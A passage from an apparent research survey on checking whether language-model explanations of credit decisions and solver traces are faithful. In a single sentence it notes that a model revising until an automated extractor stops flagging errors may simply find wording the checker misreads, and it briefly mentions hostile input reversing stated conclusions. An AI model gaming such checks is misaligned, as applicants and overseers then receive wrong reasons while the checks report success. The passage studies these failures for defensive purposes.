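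Standards from general question answering are too lenient here. Under the labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a correct detail is not an error just because the reference answer lacks it. This is sensible for questions about the world, but in an explanation of a decision it would accept "because demand rose" whenever demand had risen, even if the reasoner never used that fact.

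Summaries have to leave something out, and the law on credit refusals allows for this. US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the consumer finance regulator's official reading of the rule, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. But the reasons it gives must be the actual ones, even if their relevance is unclear, and it may not leave out a principal one.

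It is not obvious which reasons are principal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method from the US bank Wells Fargo that ranks reasons using a technique related to SHAP. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

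Every word of that notice could match the attributions. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting one changes nothing, so neither would be ranked as having any effect. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement.

A text can also mislead even when it includes all the principal reasons. Reiter gives an example from a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. In the trader example, "EGTech gained $6.90 even though the market closed at time 5" contains only facts from the trace, but it suggests that the closure was an obstacle. Reiter would count any statement that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This standard seems right for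 explanations, although it makes faithfulness depend partly on how readers interpret the text.

Some formal terms have no good equivalent in ordinary language. Allen and colleagues' system has a language model try separately to verify and to refute a statement. For "America was discovered in 1492", the model could do neither, because views differ on who discovered America. Translating this result as "false" would be wrong, and "unknown" would suggest that someone might look up the date. A renderer would do better to say in a full sentence that the system could neither confirm nor reject the statement.

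### What to ask of a short text

It is reasonable to be strict about precision at any length and flexible about recall. A wrong number or an invented cause is as serious in a short text as in a long one. General knowledge can be useful, as with tetracycline and children's teeth, but the text should mark it as background that the system did not use. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues are less strict. They ask their model to suggest why each factor might matter, and judge these suggestions by plausibility instead of faithfulness. That may be harmless in their example about football awards, but someone reading a refusal letter could easily mistake a plausible suggestion for the lender's reason.

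Which omissions are acceptable depends on what the reader needs to do. A trader checking a profit needs the size and the two prices, while an auditor should also learn that the condition about the market rests on the absence of a record. A person refused a loan needs the reasons they could correct or dispute. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone operator had turned down over her credit standing. It held that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the whole trace would not meet this standard, because the court found that neither a formula nor a detailed step-by-step description is concise and intelligible enough (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*).

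A short text should also include only claims that its stated reasons support. When Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model the eight constraints as a plain list, the model mentioned only three in its explanation and added vaguely that university rules "may restrict" when students can take some courses. Those three cannot show that semester 4 is impossible, because the conflict arises only when all eight are combined. They would support a weaker claim, such as "one obstacle is that two later courses require this one", and a student who wanted to challenge it could ask to see the other five constraints.

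## How can the translation be checked?

A bank that sends thousands of letters can't have a person compare each one with its trace, so it needs a program to do it. This is difficult because the trace is formal and the letter is prose. Methods differ in how they make the two comparable, and each misses some kinds of error.

### Matching names and numbers

The check that takes the least compute is a program that searches the trace for each name and figure in the text. It needs no language model, and it would catch a position worth $32.70 where the trace has $37.20. But it wrongly flags figures that the trace implies but doesn't state, such as the closing value of $44.10, unless the program can repeat the arithmetic.

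A program that looks up the translation's figures in the trace misses many errors. It would pass "EGTech bought at $147 and sold at $124" even if the sentence were wrong, because both figures appear in the trace. It also can't check "because demand rose", which contains no figures, or detect that a condition has been left out.

Comparing a translation's overall wording with that of a human-written one is also a poor check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured how similar machine-written explanations of SHAP values were to human-written ones, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They then reversed the features' order of importance and direction in the tables they gave the language models. The average similarity fell by at most 0.011, from about 0.92 or 0.93, because the texts still discussed the same subjects, such as goals, fouls and loans.

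### Reading the claims back out

Their main method was an extraction check. After one language model had written the explanation, another read it without seeing the SHAP values. The second model had a list of feature names and filled in a form for each feature it found in the text: the feature's rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value, if the text gave one. A plain program then compared the form with the table and calculated separate scores for ranks, signs and values, all with the same formula:

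accuracy = (1/m) × Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*)

Here xⱼ is what the extractor read for feature j, and xⱼ* is the correct entry. The function δ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and m is the number of features for which the extractor found an entry. Suppose a loan letter describes four features and gets all their directions right, but swaps the second and third in importance. It gives figures for two of the features, and one figure is wrong. Its rank accuracy is 2/4, its sign accuracy 4/4 and its value accuracy 1/2. One swap always counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy can make the text look worse than it is.

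In 2024 the researchers tested the check, with GPT-4o as the extractor, on 60 explanations they had written themselves. It flagged eight, of which seven contained real mistakes or were too ambiguous to settle and one was a false alarm. They also had GPT-4o write 60 explanations from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and the check flagged all 60. But shuffling usually moves several values at once, so these errors were easier to find than one wrong word in an otherwise accurate explanation.

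The check works only for claims the table can confirm, so it can't assess the models' suggestions about why each feature might matter. For these, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 such suggestions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently when models wrote from reversed tables, probably because the models found plausible reasons for false claims. Perplexity may therefore miss the false claims that readers most need to be warned about.

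For a rule engine's trace, the form would also need entries for conditions and dependencies. If an extractor were asked what the market's acceptance of the order depended on, it could return "only the order", and the program would then detect that the condition that the market was open is missing.

### Sending the errors back

Once a program can list the errors, a language model can try to correct them. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a loop of this kind. They started with 100 explanations of SHAP values on subjects such as credit, diabetes and exam results, and deliberately used the worst of four batches. The loop works as follows:

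1. A language model extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from the text.
2. A program compares them with the SHAP table and reports which entries are wrong.
3. A language model rewrites the text, with the table and the report in front of it.
4. The extractor reads the new version, and the process repeats until it finds no errors or reaches a limit.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of flagged texts fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. Other models needed more detailed feedback. DeepSeek-V3.2 still had 14 flagged texts when the report only listed the faulty entries, but 5 when a critic also told it what to change.

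The critic's advice could be useless. One text listed four features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The extractor correctly flagged the ranking, but the critic told the writer to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The sentences were already in order, so the writer left the faulty phrase in.

He and Martens also tried adding a critic that judged only how well the text flowed. With Claude, this left 28 texts flagged after two rewrites, and rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860. The critic would suggest grouping similar factors, which disturbed their order of importance, or even reversing a factor's direction because the true one sounded odd. Anyone who edits for style should therefore repeat the faithfulness check afterwards.

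Their version of the accuracy formula is more generous than the original because it divides by all the features and counts a missing value as correct. The loan letter with one right figure and one wrong one would score 3/4 instead of 1/2. A text that uses only "many" and "some" instead of figures can get full marks for values.

The extractor makes mistakes too. Words such as "slightly" and "minor" don't clearly rank two features, and when He and Martens allowed up to nine rewrites, misreadings were the main cause of the remaining flags. When they had five different models extract the claims and vote, Claude's remaining flagged texts fell from 3 to 1, but those of DeepSeek, the best extractor, rose from 5 to 9 in the version with a critic. All five models had misread four of the 18 texts that were misread by vote.

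A larger problem with the headline figure is that the same check both drives the rewriting and counts the successes. A writer that revises until the extractor no longer flags an error may have corrected the mistake, or it may have found wording that the extractor misreads. He and Martens inspected the texts that were still flagged but not those that had passed, and relied on the 2024 validation to assume that few errors go undetected. Rewriting for the extractor sometimes helped human readers too. One text had said only that a factor "slightly improved" a team's odds, and the new version added that it was "the second most impactful factor".

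### Translating the text back into logic

If the trace consists of logical formulas, a language model can translate the text back into a formula and a solver can compare it with the original. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) start with a computer-generated formula. A model puts it into words, and then the same model, with no record of the first step, turns the words back into logic. The solver looks for any case in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

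This check allows harmless rewording, such as shortening "it rained, it was sunny and it rained" to "it was sunny and it rained". It also catches errors that word matching misses. Suppose the text gives the first trading rule as "if a trader places an order, the market accepts it". The solver finds the case that the real rule allows but this version rules out, in which a trader places an order while the market is closed and the market doesn't accept it.

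A bad text passes only if a second mistake cancels the first. Karia and colleagues give the probability as

(1 − p_I) × (1 − p_A) × p_H

where p_I is the chance that the model words the formula correctly, p_A is the chance that it reads the wording correctly, and p_H is the chance that a misreading happens to restore the original formula. With values of 90%, 90% and 10%, only one test in a thousand goes wrong in this way. But p_H could be much higher if the same model does both jobs. A model that writes "if" where the logic has "only if" may well read its own "if" as "only if". The formula then comes back intact, and the person who read the English has learned the wrong rule.

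Translators between human languages know this problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on operator manuals for farm machinery, recounts early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" translated back perfectly into the original. It also describes a study of 52 people who used back-translation to check text in a language they couldn't read. The check raised their confidence but did not improve their translations.

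Much recent work starts the round trip with English instead, to check systems that translate English into logic. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used a language model to translate 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver compared the two formulas for each rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, 44.7% of the traffic rules passed at first. When a rule failed, the model diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong and repaired that one, which raised the pass rate to 85.3%. This took about seven model calls per repaired rule. Starting again from the beginning took about 20 calls per repaired rule and raised the pass rate only to 64.7%.

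One of the researchers then judged 25 of the first formulas without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. But 8 of the 11 that had failed were also faithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that a failed round trip often comes from an error in the translation back.

The starting point of the round trip also affects which omissions the check can find. If a formaliser drops a condition from a traffic rule, the condition will also be missing from the English version of its formula and from the second formula made from that English. The solver passes the two formulas because they have the same gap, a limitation Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. A check on a renderer starts from the trace, so the solver has the full original for comparison and will detect a missing condition, unless the model that reads the text back supplies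 it from general knowledge, such as the fact that markets have to be open.

### Keeping the answer away from the checker

An obvious precaution is to hide the expected answer from the model that reads the text back. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on formal specifications, which define what a program must do. One model puts the specification into English without seeing the original English requirement, and another compares its version with that requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the specification describes removing the last.

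The researchers scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. Their method beat a single model that saw both sides by 8.2 to 9.8 points. When they gave that single model the same list of harmless rewrites and likely errors, the lead shrank to between 4.2 and 6.0 points. Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. In a variant where the judge saw the specification as well as the English version, the method helped the weakest judge by up to 27 points and the strongest by almost nothing, so the precaution may matter less with better models.

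Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations without a language model. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether a given formula is equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book" has one reading in which they all read the same book and another in which they may have read different books, and the program accepts either. If the grammar can't analyse the sentence or the search hits its limits, the program abstains.

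The method correctly judged all 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of which had a planted error. A small Qwen model that judged the pairs directly accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the faulty ones. A round trip with a vote among three small models rejected almost everything, including 99% of the correct formulas. Larger models would probably do better.

This check leaves many questions unanswered. Clark and Katz used the program to filter questions before they reached a reasoner, and allowed a question through only if the program had certified every sentence. All the answers were right, but the system answered only 25.5% of the questions in one benchmark, 56.7% in another and 70.2% in a third. The grammar also allows some readings that people wouldn't intend, such as "no order is accepted" as the meaning of "some order is not accepted".

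Clark and Katz built this program to check formalisers, but it takes a sentence and a formula, so it could in principle check a renderer too. Renderers write freer prose than these benchmarks contain, so the program would probably abstain often. Its diagnoses do help models correct the formulas it rejects. A model told only to try again corrected 4.8% of 500 rejected formulas, while one that received the diagnosis corrected 22.8%. The figure rose to 62.6% when the model was also given acceptable formulas, but it could then copy one.

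### Testing whether one text follows from another

An *entailment model* is a language model trained to determine whether one text follows from another. A program first uses templates to turn the trace into sentences. The model then checks whether these sentences entail the explanation, which would mean the explanation added nothing, and whether the explanation entails the sentences, which would mean it left nothing out. Entailment models can be small enough to run on a laptop, so this check takes much less computation than a round trip through a large model.

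The judgements are rough, however. Amrollahi and colleagues used an entailment model to compare their original rules with the English back-translations. Among the cases the solver had passed, the model labelled 21.7% of the back-translations as stricter than the original, often because they were wordier. This label was more common among passes than failures, and only the labels for contradictory and unrelated texts helped to tell the two groups apart. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead checks coverage clause by clause in both directions, which should at least make it easier to find the clause at fault.

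*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's chain of thought by turning each sentence into logic and using a solver to test whether the facts so far entail or contradict it. If they do neither, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source documents or in common sense. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" follows from a birth year of 2005 only with the premise that a person's age can't exceed the current year minus their birth year.

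With a trace, a checker should treat most such premises as additions, because otherwise it could accept "because demand rose" by supplying the premise that demand raises prices. Many sentences are also hard to translate into logic. Only 45.2% of the chains of thought passed on simple logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. A pass was good evidence of a right answer on the puzzles, where 94.1% of the passing answers were right, compared with 75.8% of all answers. It was weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%. Sending the faults back, as in the loop of He and Martens, raised the pass rate by an average of 46% relative to its starting level.

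### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Most of these methods use one language model to check another, which works only if the two don't make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models marked one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Similarly, in *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged a fixed set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, with the source of each answer hidden, and they were more likely to accept their own.

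Using a checker from another company therefore makes sense, but it may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors were correlated across vendors and even across two different kinds of judge. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These results are compatible because an overlap of 16% can be low and still be well above chance. If two independent judges each got a tenth of cases wrong, they would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

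Asking more models doesn't help catch errors they all share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a shared error can be internally consistent, in which case a test that looks for disagreement misses it. Checks of a different kind are more useful, such as a calculation, which doesn't rely on a language model's assumptions about what a formula should mean. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) checks formal statements using a language model's direct inspection, a back-translation, a numerical test, and a test for statements that are true only because they assert nothing. A statement that fails any of these is not accepted automatically.

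### Changing the trace

A renderer can also write from those beliefs instead of from the trace. A tester can check for this by altering the trace and seeing whether the text changes to match. In the trader example, lowering the price at time 9 from $147 to $120 turns the gain into a loss of $1.20, and the text should report that loss. Moving the market's closure from time 5 to time 6 should make no difference.

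When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the SHAP tables, the models mostly followed the new ranking but often restored the original directions. Depending on the model, between 15% and 31% of the directions matched the original table, compared with about 4% expected from the models' usual error rate. The models seem to have "corrected" absurd claims in the altered tables, such as that scoring five goals reduces a team's chance of an award. With data on students, they most often restored the direction for past exam failures.

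An ordinary test can't reveal that a language model is following common sense instead of the table of attributions, because the two usually agree. But real attributions can also be strange. In one of He and Martens's cases, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text described it as a disadvantage. The explanation sounded sensible and gave the reader no hint that the prediction model had done something odd.

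This test needs a new trace and a new text for every change, so it is better for testing a renderer before use than for checking each letter. It shows how a renderer tends to behave, but can't establish that a particular text is right. The wording may also differ in ways unrelated to the change. *LGMT* (2026), a tool for testing logical reasoning, deals with this by having the model reword only the statements that changed. To examine the whole explanation, a tester could render the same trace twice and disregard any differences that also appear between those two texts.

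### Why a program should print the conclusion

The conclusion is usually the most important sentence in an explanation and the easiest to get right. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) model a system in which a formaliser formalises the problem, a reasoner decides it and a renderer narrates the result. The reasoner is a solver that issues a certificate with its verdict.

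The certificate proves only that the verdict is right for that formula. It can't show that the formula matches the question or that the answer matches the verdict. Verdicts are also easy to misreport. To find out whether some trading rules are safe, someone might ask a solver for a case in which the market accepts an order while closed. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no such case exists and the rules are safe, but the word sounds like bad news.

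Huang and Deng compare three programs that could watch for reversed conclusions. Suppose the verified verdict is "unsatisfiable" and the rules are therefore safe.

| What the program compares | A wrong answer that it accepts |
|---|---|
| The verdict given in the text and the verified verdict | "There is no such case, so the rules are unsafe." |
| The verdict given in the text and the conclusion in the text | "There is such a case, so the rules are unsafe." |
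| The conclusion in the text and the conclusion that follows from the verified verdict | None |

Their first theorem is that only the last comparison catches every reversal without raising false alarms. But a program has to work out the correct conclusion before it can make this comparison. This leads to their second theorem, that any system that can detect every reversal can also prevent them all by printing the conclusion it has worked out. If the formula represents the question correctly, no reversed conclusion can then reach the user. So there is little point in letting a language model write "safe" or "unsafe" and checking it afterwards.

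Printing also means the program doesn't have to work out which conclusion a text states. The theorems assume it can do this. In the experiments this was easy because the models answered in a fixed two-line format, but a free-form letter would need another extraction step, which would make its own mistakes.

Huang and Deng tested five open models on small logic problems by giving them the verdict and asking them to report it. Under ordinary conditions, four never reversed a conclusion, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 4 of 240 trials. Hostile text in the model's input can reverse the stated conclusion even when the verdict is correct and certified.

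A program can check a yes-or-no conclusion against the other system's verdict, because only two answers are possible and the verdict determines which is right. Checking the reasons is harder because many texts can be faithful to the same trace, and the best choice depends on whether the reader is a trader or an auditor. A program can compute the facts that belong in the explanation, but there is no single correct paragraph for it to compare with the model's or print instead. It could print the reasons from templates, but then the language model would be unnecessary.

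A correct conclusion also doesn't show that the reasons given with it are correct. A program could print "application refused" above a letter that gives the length of the loan as the reason when the deciding factor was an unpaid debt, and the letter would pass all three comparisons in the table. A designer can have the program also print the figures and the conditions of each rule, leaving the language model to write only the sentences that connect them. Those sentences would still need one of the other checks, since a misplaced "because" can give the applicant the wrong reason even if every figure is right.

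## How faithful are language models when they are tested as translators?

When researchers test language models as translators, the models copy numbers almost perfectly but make more mistakes in explaining how those numbers affected the result.

### Two thousand letters

In October 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests. They used records of German loan applicants from the 1970s, employees of Saudi companies, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each group they trained a statistical model and picked 100 people whose predicted risk was high enough to trigger an unfavourable decision. Loan applicants are refused a loan. The researchers made up the consequences for the other groups: employees who seem likely to leave get no promotion, students who seem likely to fail must take remedial classes, and applicants who seem likely to fail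 the bar exam don't get into law school.

Five language models then wrote letters of at most 250 words to each of the 400 people. The prompt contained the person's details, typical values for people with a favourable outcome, the predicted risk, the cut-off, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. A sixth model, Grok 4.20, extracted the claims from the letters without seeing the right answers. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

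The table shows the average accuracy across the four datasets. "Directions" are claims about whether an input counted for or against the person, and "order" is the ranking of the three inputs by importance.

| Model | Figures | Directions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
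| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Claude got about 17 of 1,200 directions wrong, so at most one letter in 24 contains a wrong direction. GPT-4o mini averaged nearly one per letter. The small gap between Claude and GPT-4.1 on figures means little, because Grok misread three figures in the 100 letters the researchers checked.

Even the best models sometimes got the order wrong. On the German loans, Claude put 16% of the inputs in the wrong position. Swapping two inputs misplaces both, so this probably affected around 20 of the 100 letters. An applicant who receives such a letter and can change only one thing before reapplying might change the wrong one. The test was also fairly easy, since each letter had only three inputs to explain and the prompt listed them in the right order.

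### When the data contradict common sense

In 86% of the cases where a letter got an input's direction wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason against them. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral, did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable inputs, and Claude did it with 3%. These percentages imply that about 40% of all the inputs were favourable. A program that blamed the decision on every input would therefore get about 60% of directions right, and GPT-4o mini's 71.2% is not much better.

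Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. One cause is that the model relies on prior associations instead of the data. In the German records, three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

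The clearest case is in the Saudi data, where one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 cases. Many managers would agree with its explanation that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", but the prediction model had learned the opposite pattern.

Accuracy depends heavily on the data. GPT-4o mini got 60.5% of directions right on the German loans and 89.2% on the law school applications. Ministral got 92.8% on the law school applications, about the same as GPT-4.1 on the German loans (92.7%). A bank that chooses a renderer by its score on someone else's data could find it much less accurate on its own, especially if the bank's prediction model has learned some odd patterns.

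### When nothing supports the decision

The other cause is that the model makes up a reason when it has no good one to report. A third of the Portuguese students had to take remedial classes even though all three top inputs pointed towards passing. This is probably because the researchers had set the cut-off at a 10% chance of failing, so a student with an 85% chance of passing would still have to attend.

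The prompt included both the predicted risk and the cut-off, so the models could have written an honest letter saying that the student's record was good but that everyone with a risk of 10% or more takes the classes. Instead, Mistral Large and Ministral described strengths as weaknesses, writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. In letters to Saudi employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and added that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". It had replaced the employee's own value with the most common value among employees with a favourable outcome, then based an explanation on it.

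The instructions probably made this worse. The researchers required every letter to explain why the decision had gone against the person and which inputs mattered most. A model that follows this closely will give a reason for refusal even when none of the top inputs points towards one. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in the degree planner when a student's question wrongly assumed that semester 3 was impossible. Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid the problem by having the solver check for a conflict first. If there isn't one, the system reports that the student's alternative is just as good. Similarly, when none of the top inputs points towards refusal, a lender could have a program print a fixed sentence about the cut-off instead of using the language model.

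### Who gets the worse letter?

These mistakes don't depend directly on a person's sex or age, but they affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. Because GPT-4o mini almost always got this value wrong, it gave the right direction for the most important input in 37% of letters to women and 70% of letters to men. It did so in 34% of letters to employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of letters to older employees.

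Van den Bulck and colleagues traced the cause of the errors by writing more letters. They either removed details such as sex, age and race, which the prediction models had never used, from the prompt or changed one of them and left everything else alone. When they relabelled the young Saudi employees as older, GPT-4o mini's accuracy only fell from 34% to 32%, so the employees' experience had caused the errors, not their age.

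Invented reasons were also unevenly spread across groups. Among students in poor health, 44% had three top inputs that all pointed towards passing, compared with 25% of the others. When health and other personal details were hidden, Mistral Large got 83% of directions right for students in poor health and 92% for the rest. The gaps did not always disadvantage the group one might expect. When age was hidden, GPT-4o mini ranked the inputs less accurately for loan applicants over 30 than for younger ones (64% compared with 86%).

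Hiding these details is an obvious precaution, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from other values, and it made one problem worse. When the details were hidden, GPT-4o mini correctly reported the second most important value for Saudi employees without health issues 71% of the time, down from 91%. After inspecting the letters, the researchers linked this drop to invented values, though it isn't clear why hiding the details would make these more likely.

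The details themselves had more effect on what the letters included. When Claude knew a law school applicant's race, it added a sentence such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision" to 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white lowered the 38% to 10%.

This disclaimer is stronger than the record supports. Race was not an input to the prediction model, but it may still have played an indirect role through other inputs correlated with it. The disclaimer also takes up space in a 250-word letter. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 28.0% of the inputs outside the top three when race was hidden and 14.7% when it was shown. The loss is small in absolute terms because the law data have only three such inputs, so the average falls from about 0.8 extra facts per letter to 0.4.

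GPT-4o mini's treatment of health seems more harmful. It mentioned health in 28% of letters to students in poor health and 2% of letters to the others. When the researchers relabelled healthy students as being in bad health, it mentioned health in 44% of their letters, up from 2%. In nearly half of the mentions in letters to students in poor health, it claimed that their health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used it. A student who believed this might try to dispute a reason that played no part in the prediction.

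The letters also differed in tone, which the researchers scored by counting positive and negative words. The score runs from −1, if all such words are negative, to 1, if all are positive. GPT-4.1's letters to girls averaged 0.44 and its letters to boys 0.37. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36, so the label was responsible. But the effect is small, equivalent to changing less than one word from positive to negative in a letter with 20 such words. The word list also comes from research on product reviews rather than letters.

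The researchers found no significant differences between groups when they used Claude or GPT-4.1 and hid the personal details. Many of the groups had only around 50 people, so they could have missed smaller differences.

### Longer arguments

The letters needed only three reasons each. An explanation of why a plan is impossible often needs more, and language models then start to leave things out. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o on two planning problems, the degree planner and project scheduling. In project scheduling, the goal is to finish the project as early as possible when some tasks have to wait for others and the tasks share limited resources.

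In the degree planner, each combination of a course and a semester has a variable x, which is 1 if the plan puts the course in that semester and 0 if it doesn't. A student's question about why Programming Fundamentals (PF) isn't in semester 4 becomes the constraint

x(PF, 4) = 1

and the demand for an equally good plan becomes

f(x) ≤ f*

Here f measures how far a plan falls short of the skills needed for the student's chosen job, and f* is the score of the recommended plan.

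If no plan can meet both demands and follow the university's rules, a simple way to find a minimal conflict is to remove the constraints one at a time, putting one back only if the problem becomes solvable without it. Every constraint that remains at the end is necessary for the conflict.

The program builds the "graph of reasons" by linking any two constraints that share a variable. The rule that Programming Techniques is not taught in autumn shares no variable with the student's request, but it connects to the request through the rule that Programming Fundamentals must come before Programming Techniques.

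The graph of a minimal conflict is always connected. If it split into two parts with no variables in common, each part would have an assignment of courses that satisfies it, because the conflict is minimal. The two assignments together would then satisfy every constraint, so there would be no conflict. Every constraint in the graph therefore has some connection to the student's question.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the same reasons twice, once as a plain list and once with the links included. They compared 65 pairs of explanations for each problem. "Completeness" is the share of the reasons that the explanation mentioned.

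| Problem | Completeness from list | Completeness from graph | Words from list | Words from graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree planning | 64% | 84% | 62 | 82 |
| Project scheduling | 69% | 85% | 85 | 107 |

The links helped most with longer arguments. When there were fewer than five reasons, GPT-4o could mention them all from the plain list. With five to ten reasons, explanations written from the graph included about 30% more of them than explanations written from the list, and with more than ten, about 20% more.

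GPT-4o's explanations grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of reasons they covered. A plain instruction to mention every item on the list might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the researchers compared only these two prompts. They also measured completeness and readability but not errors, so an explanation could get full marks for completeness even if it connected the reasons wrongly.

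At an average completeness of 84%, an explanation of an argument with eight reasons would leave out more than one of them on average, and the rest would no longer prove the conclusion. The share of texts that mention every reason would therefore be a more useful measure for this kind of explanation than average completeness.

Even a careful model should be more likely to leave something out of a longer argument. Suppose a model keeps each condition 97% of the time, and its omissions are independent. It would then fully reproduce a four-condition argument 89% of the time, but a 20-condition argument only 54% of the time. Real omissions probably aren't independent, since a model that shortens one step may well shorten similar ones. Omissions can also occur in short texts. The model that Baldazzi and colleagues used left out a comparison from an explanation of just four sentences.

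The templates of Colombo and colleagues avoid this problem because a program fills in every slot, however long the proof is. The reader may still have to read a very long text.

### Labels that are hard to read

A renderer can also fail because it doesn't understand the terms in the trace. In the knowledge graph Freebase, for example, one relation is labelled "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team". In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models explain rules made of such labels. A program found the rules by searching the data for regularities, for example that a mother's husband is usually the child's father. The models explained single rules rather than whole chains of reasoning, but a trace consists of such rules.

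Three people rated the correctness of explanations of 100 rules on a scale from 1 to 5. To get a 5, an explanation had to include every part of the rule in the right logical order.

| Model and prompt | Average correctness |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 3.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types | 4.21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.28 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.45 |
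| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and step-by-step reasoning | 4.67 |

The "types" specify what each variable stands for, such as an event or a sports championship. Including them improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score more than step-by-step reasoning did. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini improved the score even more, by 0.39 points on the same prompt.

In this test, additions were more common than omissions. With the basic prompt, 100 explanations contained about 31 invented things or relations and left out about 16. This reverses the pattern in the planning explanations, probably because the rules here were short but obscure. No rule had more than three parts, so there was little to leave out. When a label joined two relations into one long string, the model tended to make things up to explain it. Explanations of rules with joined labels contained about 35 invented things per 100, compared with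 18 for rules with ordinary labels.

Longer rules also scored lower, with an average of 3.78 for three-part rules and 4.22 for two-part rules. The gap almost disappeared when the prompt included the types (4.18 and 4.25). Raters found the three-part rules slightly more sensible than the two-part ones, so strange content does not explain the lower scores. As with the graph of reasons, the model performed better on a longer input when someone had already done some of the interpretation.

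This is a good argument for a glossary like the Vadalog pipeline's, which gives every relation a phrase in plain English. Someone who knows the data can write each phrase once and check it. Without a glossary, the language model has to infer what a label means each time, and its interpretations may vary.

Gemini occasionally added "Note: This rule is likely flawed" to its explanations. The note is strictly an addition, but it's a much better response to a strange rule than GPT-4o mini's unmarked corrections in the Saudi letters, because the reader gets the rule unchanged and a warning to check it.

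### Better models

Stronger models made fewer mistakes in both the letters and the rule explanations. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that faithfulness is becoming something institutions can buy, because the two most expensive models in their test were also the most accurate. But each letter costs very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, so writing 250 words costs about a quarter of a cent, and reading the prompt costs roughly the same.

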